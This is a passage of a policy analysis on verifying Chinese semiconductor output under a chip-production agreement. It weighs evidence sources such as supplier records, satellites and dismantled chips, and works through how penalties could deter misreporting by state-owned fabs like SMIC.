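Customers know how many wafers or chips they received. SMIC's five largest customers accounted for 35.8% of its revenue in 2025, so an inspector with access to a few companies' records could check a substantial part of its sales. But the Chinese state can influence most of SMIC's customers. Customers outside China provided 14.4% of revenue in 2025 and only 9.8% in the second quarter of 2026, and they are unlikely to be buying the advanced chips that matter most.

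SMIC delivers some wafers directly to packaging companies that its customers choose, and these companies could count the dies. But the state can control packaging companies too. The central state company China Resources has controlled JCET, China's largest packaging company, since 2024, with a stake of about 22.5%. A match between JCET's records and SMIC's would therefore be weaker evidence.

Foreign equipment makers have better evidence of capacity. Suppose a supplier's records show that a fab has ten advanced lithography machines. Each can expose 200 wafers an hour, and an advanced wafer has to pass through them 40 times. All three numbers are assumptions. Over a 30-day month, the machines could then complete at most

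10 × 200 × 24 × 30 ÷ 40 = 36,000 wafers.

If the fab declared 50,000 advanced wafers, it would have to explain where it got more machines, but if it declared 15,000, the supplier's records couldn't show whether the remaining machine time went to older chips, repairs or undeclared production. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC's newest process relies heavily on multiple patterning, in which machines expose a layer several times to produce finer details. Any estimate of output based on the fab's machines therefore needs the number of passes per wafer.

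China can't order ASML or a Japanese chemical supplier to falsify records, but it can threaten their sales. It showed how in 2023, when it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American firm. The suppliers' home governments can also influence them, and may share American concerns about Chinese chips. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object if the only equipment records came from governments that were trying to hold back China's industry.

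Customs statistics help check individual suppliers. Japan and the Netherlands publish the value of chip-making equipment they export to China, and China publishes its imports. Analysts can compare the two, but the figures cover whole countries and don't show which fab received a machine.

This evidence becomes weaker as Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones, because each replacement deprives outsiders of a foreign company's delivery records. The state may also have influence over the seller as well as the fab, since the Big Fund owns shares in Naura and other toolmakers. Export controls speed up this replacement. When the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, it gave Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy from CXMT.

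### Satellites and electricity

Satellite operators can photograph a fab without China's permission. Their images show when construction starts, how large the building is, and whether the owner has added cooling equipment or a new power supply. The Financial Times used such images to investigate the fabs in Guanlan. A series of photographs can expose an undeclared site or contradict a claim that expansion has stopped.

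Satellite photographs can't show which process generation a fab uses, and a company can replace old machines with new ones without visibly changing the building. The photographs are therefore better for checking whether a declaration lists every fab than whether it describes each one correctly, and better for finding new buildings than a hidden production line in an old one. Access to commercial images also isn't guaranteed, because a satellite operator's home government can restrict what it sells. Governments with their own satellites are less affected by such restrictions, but they may not want to reveal how much detail their images show.

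Electricity use gives a better idea of whether machines are running. Fabs use a great deal of power even when production is low, because they keep their air clean and their temperature steady all day, but a large increase could still show that a fab had added machines. State-owned companies run China's grid and read the meters, so outsiders can't treat official readings as independent. Thermal cameras on satellites can detect heat from cooling systems, but estimating the number of wafers from that heat would be difficult.

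Companies listed in Hong Kong, such as SMIC, have to report their energy use. An analyst could calculate SMIC's electricity use per wafer and look for an increase, since advanced wafers need more processing. A new fab running below capacity might cause the same increase, so it would justify questions but would not prove that SMIC had made undeclared chips.

### Employees and dismantled chips

SMIC has about 20,000 employees, judging by the number and share who work in research. Only a small fraction would know the yield of an advanced process, but many could notice an undeclared production line. SMIC has its technical staff sign confidentiality and non-compete agreements, which are also normal at private chipmakers.

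China's espionage law, broadened in 2023, and its state secrets law, broadened in 2024, make talking to foreigners much riskier. An engineer who passed a fab's test data to a foreign inspector could face prison even if the fab were privately owned. Former employees who live abroad are safer, but their families may not be, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. An agreement could help by requiring each government to let inspectors interview staff in private, though employees would have to trust their government to keep that promise.

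Once a chip has left the country, laboratories can open it, photograph its layers and measure its circuits without the state's permission, as SemiAnalysis did with the Kirin 9030. This can prove that a fab has mastered a process its owner has never mentioned. It can also correct a false assumption about where a chip was made. The Canadian firm TechInsights found dies made by TSMC in some of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, so counting every Ascend chip as made by SMIC would overstate Chinese production.

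China can't order a foreign laboratory to change its findings, but it has tried to limit their work. In October 2025 it put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list and barred Chinese organisations from dealing with the firm or giving it information. Laboratories can still buy phones in shops, but getting AI chips from a guarded data centre would be much harder.

One dismantled chip says nothing about how many others exist, but several might. If a manufacturer numbers its chips in sequence from 1, and a random sample of k chips has a highest number of m, a good estimate of the total is

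N ≈ m + m/k − 1.

If chips are numbered in sequence from 1 and the highest serial number among five chosen at random is 80,000, the estimated total is about 96,000. Allied statisticians used this method on German tanks in the Second World War. They estimated that Germany had made 327 tanks in August 1942. German records later showed 342, while ordinary intelligence reports had suggested 1,550. A chipmaker could defeat the method by using random serial numbers. The parties to an agreement could prevent this by requiring sequential numbers and letting inspectors choose which chips to examine.

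### What inspectors could add

International inspectors could check what the other sources miss. They could count the machines inside a building found by satellite, compare delivery records with the equipment on the floor, and measure yields from test data and scrapped dies. Earlier treaties show that state-owned producers can accept such visits.

The inspectors' independence, like that of the auditors in Gujarat, would depend on who chose and paid them. China couldn't dismiss an inspector employed by an international body, but it could delay a visa, limit a visit to certain rooms or claim that a production line was a military secret. The other parties could at least see that it had done so and treat the missing figures with suspicion, which is much harder when a company stops publishing a figure in its annual report.

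Inspectors should visit unlisted fabs first. At SMIC, they could start with audited revenue and inventory figures and focus on finding the advanced wafers within the total. At a city-owned fab with no public accounts, they might have to find out for themselves even how many machines it has.

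## Who bears the penalty when a state-owned firm misreports

Finding a false figure deters the next one only if the discovery costs something to whoever chose to misreport. For a private fab, a fine can do this. Suppose a firm gains 100 by misreporting (in millions of dollars, say), regulators catch it 30% of the time, and they then fine it 500. Its expected fine is

0.3 × 500 = 150.

The expected penalty is more than the gain from misreporting, so a firm that cares only about money will report truthfully. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the firm keeps its gain even when regulators catch it.

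The result changes if the state owns part of the firm, because the state also collects the fine.

| State's share of the firm | State collects | State loses through its shares | State's net result | Other shareholders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | +500 | 500 |
| 40% | 500 | 200 | +300 | 300 |
| 100% | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The state never loses money on this fine. With a 40% stake it gains 300 at the expense of the other shareholders, and as sole owner it breaks even. A domestic fine of any size therefore can't deter the state itself.

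The fine can still deter a firm that misreports on its own initiative, because private shareholders lose money and may press the managers to be honest. A city that owns part of a fab also loses money when Beijing collects the fine. With a 40% stake, the city would receive 40 of the 100 gained from hidden production and expect to lose 60 of the expected fine of 150. But cities also want jobs and tax revenue, which they receive even without owning shares. If hidden production brings the city another 30 in these benefits, its total gain is 70 and the fine no longer deters it. If regulators were lenient and caught state-owned firms only 15% of the time, the expected fine would fall to 75, which wouldn't deter even a firm with no such benefits.

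To deter the state, a penalty has to cost it something that it doesn't get back. If the state gains 100 and the other parties have a 30% chance of finding out, that penalty must exceed

100 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 333.

Better inspections reduce the figure. With a 60% chance of discovery, a penalty of 167 is enough.

If the state wants the hidden chips for its own purposes, an outside fine on the firm would have to be larger than 333, because the state would bear the fine only through its shares. The fine would have to be about 540 at SMSC, where the state's total financial interest is about 62%, and about 1,360 at SMIC, where the known state holdings are 24.5%. A large state holding therefore makes it easier for outsiders to punish a government through its chipmaker. A fine on Huawei would cost the state nothing as a shareholder, but the government would still suffer if the fine damaged a firm it relies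 on.

### The Big Fund investigations

A state can reimburse a firm's fine, but an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally. China has used severe personal penalties in its chip industry since July 2022, when it began investigating Lu Jun, Ding Wenwu and Wang Wenzhong. It began investigating Ren Kai that September. Lu and Ren had served on SMIC's board.

| Person | Former post | Published accusation | Latest known outcome |
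|---|---|---|---|
| Lu Jun | Chief executive of Sino IC Capital, the Big Fund's manager | Bribery, embezzlement, abuse of power | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| Ding Wenwu | President of the Big Fund | "Serious violations of discipline and laws" | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| Wang Wenzhong | Partner at a Shenzhen sub-fund | No details | None published by January 2023 |
| Ren Kai | Vice-president of Sino IC Capital | No details | None published by January 2023 |
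| Zhao Weiguo | Chairman of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup | Corruption and embezzlement | Suspended death sentence, May 2025 |

The published accusations concern corruption, not false production figures. The Communist Party expelled Lu in January 2023. Investigators accused him of buying and decorating company properties for his own enjoyment and accepting improper gifts, as Cao reported in *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft*. They then passed his case to prosecutors, according to Caixin's *Ex-Manager of China's Semiconductor 'Big Fund' Handed Over to Prosecutors* (2023). South China Morning Post's *China's state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal* explains that the phrase in the accusation against Ding usually means corruption. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* gives the status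 of both cases in early 2026, and there seems to be no public report of a verdict since.

Zhao never worked for the Big Fund, but he came under investigation in the same crackdown. He embezzled more than 470 million yuan of state assets, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). His death sentence becomes life imprisonment if he commits no further crimes for two years. The court also fined him 12 million yuan, partly for damaging the interests of a listed company, as The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence* reports. His conviction for harming the listed company is the closest any of these cases comes to an offence against investors, but it was not for reporting false figures.

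Other state industries have had similar cases. In January 2026 a Shanghai court gave Zheng Jianhua, the former chairman of the state-owned manufacturer Shanghai Electric, a suspended death sentence for bribery and abuse of power, according to Caixin's *Former Shanghai Electric Chair Gets Suspended Death Sentence in Graft Case* (2026).

These sentences give managers strong reasons not to steal from the state. They may also discourage managers from hiding bad yields from Beijing, since a fab that reports false results can waste a great deal of public money, but none of the cases tests this. They do not protect the other parties to an agreement against false figures that Beijing wants. A manager who refused to falsify records, or who told inspectors the truth, would have to fear the same investigators. An agreement could require each government to prosecute people who falsify production records,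 which would help against falsification by firms and cities.

### What SMIC and its shareholders owe investors

When SMIC listed in Shanghai on 16 July 2020, the company and its large shareholders agreed to face penalties if the listing prospectus contained false or misleading statements or left out something important. SMIC still lists these penalties as in effect.

| Who made the promise | What they must do after an official finding | Deadline to begin |
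|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Buy back all the new shares, if it obtained the listing by fraud | 5 working days |
| SMIC | Compensate investors for their losses | 5 working days |
| Substantial shareholders | Compensate investors for their losses | 10 working days |
| Domestic shareholders with indirect stakes above 5% | Compensate investors for their losses | 3 working days |
| Directors and senior managers | Compensate investors for their losses | 3 working days |

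A buyback would be a heavy penalty. Returning the roughly 53 billion yuan raised in the offering would cost SMIC nearly US$8 billion, more than its revenue of US$5.5 billion in the first half of 2026. The large shareholders promised only to "urge" SMIC to start the buyback, so they don't have to buy any shares themselves.

Their promise to compensate investors is more demanding because it makes them liable themselves, while a shareholder normally risks only the value of its shares. Compensation also avoids the circular payment in the fine example, because the money goes to investors instead of the treasury. If SMIC paid 500 in compensation, its known state shareholders would lose about 122 through their shares, and the state would collect no fine. If the state shareholders had to pay the 500 themselves, the state would bear most or all of it.

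For the purchase of SMNC, SMIC's large shareholders and the sellers also vouched for the information they provided. If the securities regulator or judicial authorities investigated them over false information, they would have to freeze their SMIC shares until the investigation ended. If investigators found wrongdoing, the shares would go towards compensating investors. SMIC lists this promise as lasting until the deal was completed, which happened in June 2026.

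A false chip declaration would trigger these promises only if the same falsehood appeared in the documents they cover. Other Chinese securities law applies to SMIC's regular reports, but SMIC doesn't publish its output of advanced chips. It could therefore give inspectors a false figure without contradicting anything it had told investors.

The promises also depend on a Chinese authority finding fault. For SMIC's own promises, that authority is the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) or another competent department; for the shareholders' promise to compensate investors, it can also be a court. SMIC and its directors agreed that disputes over the Shanghai shares would go to courts in mainland China, not Hong Kong. If the government had ordered the falsehood, its own regulator or courts would have to expose it before anyone paid.

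Chinese authorities can punish a false filing severely when they want to. Lin (2026), in *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China*, describes the case of Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a company controlled by its chairman and his wife. It overstated its cash by as much as 88.7 billion yuan. The CSRC opened its investigation in December 2018 and imposed penalties in May 2020. In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered the company to pay 2.459 billion yuan to 52,037 investors, and made the auditor and several individuals liable for the full amount too. The chairman was sentenced to 12 years in prison.

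The Kangmei case took almost three years from the start of the investigation to the compensation order. In 35 months, the example fab that hides 64,000 good dies a month would hide 2.2 million. Lin concludes that despite such cases, China's stock market still doesn't do enough to deter fraud by controlling shareholders.

The regulator has had its own corruption problem. In September 2026 a court sentenced Wang Jianjun, a former vice-chairman of the CSRC, to life in prison for taking bribes worth 93.4 million yuan, according to Xinhua's *Former deputy chief of China's securities regulator sentenced to life imprisonment* (2026). Between 2005 and 2019 he had helped companies with stock-market listings and other matters in return for the bribes. The reported verdict does not connect him to SMIC, which listed in Shanghai in 2020. The case shows that a company could buy help from a senior official,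 and that Beijing eventually punished the official.

### When a state answers for a firm's conduct

In a dispute between governments, the question is whether the law treats the misreporting as an act of the state. The general rules are in the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as existing law.

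A state is responsible when conduct that is legally its own breaches one of its obligations. Under Article 4, the conduct of any part of government, including a city government, counts as the state's own. If Shenzhen city officials falsified a fab's figures, China couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the city. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity.

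Bekker (2023), in *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, quotes a United Nations definition under which even a significant minority stake can make a firm state-owned, so SMIC might qualify. But ownership alone doesn't make a firm's conduct the state's. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the firm must be using governmental powers given to it by law (Article 5) or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8).

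Courts have set a high standard for the control a state must have before it is responsible for another party's conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that heavy American subsidies to the contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to hold Iran responsible when its state oil company in effect seized property, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. By the same reasoning, the Big Fund's shares and directors at SMIC would not prove that China had ordered SMIC to misreport.

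A signed declaration mostly removes this difficulty, because the signature is the government's own act. If the treaty requires declarations to be accurate, a false one is a breach even if the firm deceived the government, since the articles contain no general requirement of intent. If the treaty requires only reasonable care in collecting the figures, a deceived government could argue that it met its obligation, though that argument would be weaker if the government had directors on the firm's board. Negotiators could avoid this dispute by requiring accuracy itself.

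The remedies in the articles are mild. The responsible state must stop the breach and repair the damage by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or offering something like an apology. Compensation covers only damage that has a monetary value, and the other parties would struggle to set one for a false chip count. Restoring the earlier situation might mean destroying the hidden chips, which removes the gain but adds no penalty, so a state that sometimes escapes discovery would still gain on average.

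An injured state can also take countermeasures, temporarily suspending some of its own obligations towards the violator. It normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and stop once the violator complies. Every other party to a production cap could probably claim to be injured, because Article 42 covers breaches that radically change the position of all the other parties.

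These limits make sense when the aim is to end a breach, but they weaken deterrence. If a breach causes an injury of 100 and countermeasures impose an equal loss on the violator, a 30% chance of discovery makes the expected loss only 30. Negotiators can avoid this problem by writing special rules into the treaty, which take priority over the general ones under Article 55.

### Penalties measured in chips

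A treaty could set the penalty in lost production, which, unlike a fine, a state can't return to itself. The draft by Scher and colleagues imposes a halt on fabs that monitors can't track, and the same halt could punish misreporting.

The example fab makes 320,000 good dies a month and hides 64,000 of them, or 768,000 in a year. If inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering a year of this, a halt in production has to cost the state more than

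768,000 ÷ 0.3 = 2.56 million dies,

which is eight months of the fab's output. If inspectors also destroyed the 768,000 hidden dies, a halt of about five and a half months would be enough. OPEC+ asks members that exceed their quotas to make up for it with later cuts. Repaying one die for each hidden die would be far too little here, because the state would expect to repay only 30% of what it hid.

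Private shareholders, employees and customers would share the losses from a production halt. At SMSC, the state would bear about 62% of the lost profit and would also lose chips that it wants for reasons other than profit. The government would also lose those chips if a private fab halted production, so the effect of a halt on the state depends much less on ownership than the effect of a fine does.

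Tighter inspection is easier to impose. The firm loses some of its trade secrets, but the agreement stays in force and the parties learn more about the fab. If additional visits raised the chance of discovery from 30% to 60%, they would halve the penalty needed to deter the next violation. Inspectors could start the visits while the parties still disagreed about who was to blame.

Suspending benefits works only if the agreement provides something that a government would miss, such as access to foreign machines or computing services. Withdrawal is the most drastic response and may be the least useful, because it ends the inspections and lets the violator produce as many chips as it can. It would hurt China mainly if China valued the limits on American AI development more than its own freedom to make chips. The other parties would also lose the agreement's protection, which makes their threat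 to leave less convincing.

### How much threat remains against SMIC

The United States has restricted exports to SMIC since 2020, so the company may fear another round less than it did the first. SMIC's revenue rose 23.7% in the first half of 2026, and its profit attributable to shareholders more than doubled. Customers outside China provide 9.8% of its revenue, so losing them all would cost it only about US$1.1 billion a year at its first-half sales rate.

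A tighter ban on spare parts, materials and repairs could do more damage. SMIC lists shortages of equipment, parts, raw materials, software and support among the risks to its business. But such a ban would also send more orders to Chinese suppliers such as Naura, in which the Big Fund owns shares, so the state would recover part of its loss.

Washington can still act against China more broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule issued on 16 November 2026, restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. These limits affect Chinese users of AI chips more than SMIC, which might gain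 customers from them.

Deterrence depends on how much more loss the other parties could impose. Suppose that all possible restrictions together would cause China a loss of 500, and that existing ones already cause 300. The other parties can then threaten only a further 200, less than the 333 needed in the earlier example. If, at the start of an agreement, they lifted restrictions that cause 200 of the existing loss, they could then threaten 400. Lifting restrictions would therefore both reward China for joining and make punishment more effective.

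The reward should be one that the other parties can take back. A lithography machine stays in the fab after an export ban returns and can keep producing chips for years. Spare parts, repairs, software updates and chemicals are safer rewards because the fab needs them continually. Washington would find even these politically difficult to offer, because it imposed the restrictions to slow China's progress in advanced chips, not to punish false reporting.

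China would also have to believe that honesty would spare it from new restrictions. The November rule came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it economic coercion and said that it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). If China expected a 10% chance of the same penalty even when it reported honestly, cheating would raise the chance by only 20 percentage points. The penalty would then have to exceed

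100 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 500,

and the threat of 400 would be too small. A promise to leave honest declarants alone could therefore do as much for deterrence as a larger punishment.

### Deciding penalties before or after a violation

Governments that discover a false declaration may prefer to do nothing, because they want to protect their trade with the violator or worry that a dispute will end the agreement. If a declarant thinks there is a 50% chance that the others will act, the necessary penalty doubles from 333 to 667. Penalties agreed in advance reduce this doubt, and they apply equally to SMIC and Intel if the parties write them before they know who will cheat.

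An agreed penalty is of little use if the accused government can block it, as the United States and China could with the vetoes that the draft by Scher and colleagues gives them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem by having United Nations sanctions return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the procedure couldn't guarantee that every government would apply the penalty.

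The main argument for deciding the penalty afterwards is that false figures differ in seriousness, and the parties can then fit the penalty to what they found. The unexplained gap of 510,000 wafers in SMIC's figures for 2025 could come entirely from definitions, and it would be absurd to close a fab over it. Inspectors might also hesitate to report a small discrepancy if they knew that it would automatically stop production. A fixed penalty also lets a state calculate in advance whether cheating is worthwhile. A state that expected to gain 500 from hidden chips would accept a 30% chance of losing 333.

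Fixed penalties can also discourage a government from correcting its own declaration. Suppose officials learn after signing that a fab deceived them. If the penalty is 333 whether they confess or inspectors catch them, they will do better by keeping quiet, which carries an average penalty of 100. Confessing is the better choice only if its penalty is below 100. An agreement should therefore set a much lower penalty for errors that a government reports before inspectors find them, and this is easier to promise convincingly in advance.

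The November export rule combines the two approaches. It warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls, but leaves the choice among them for later. A chip agreement could go further by making the milder responses automatic. An unexplained discrepancy would bring extra inspections within days, and refusing to admit inspectors to a fab would halt production there. The parties would decide whether to impose longer halts or restore trade restrictions once they knew how many chips were missing and who had hidden them.

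SMIC's promises to investors have deadlines of a few working days, but these start only once a Chinese authority has made a decision. In a chip agreement, the decision that starts the process would have to come from inspectors or a panel that the accused government could not appoint alone or overrule.
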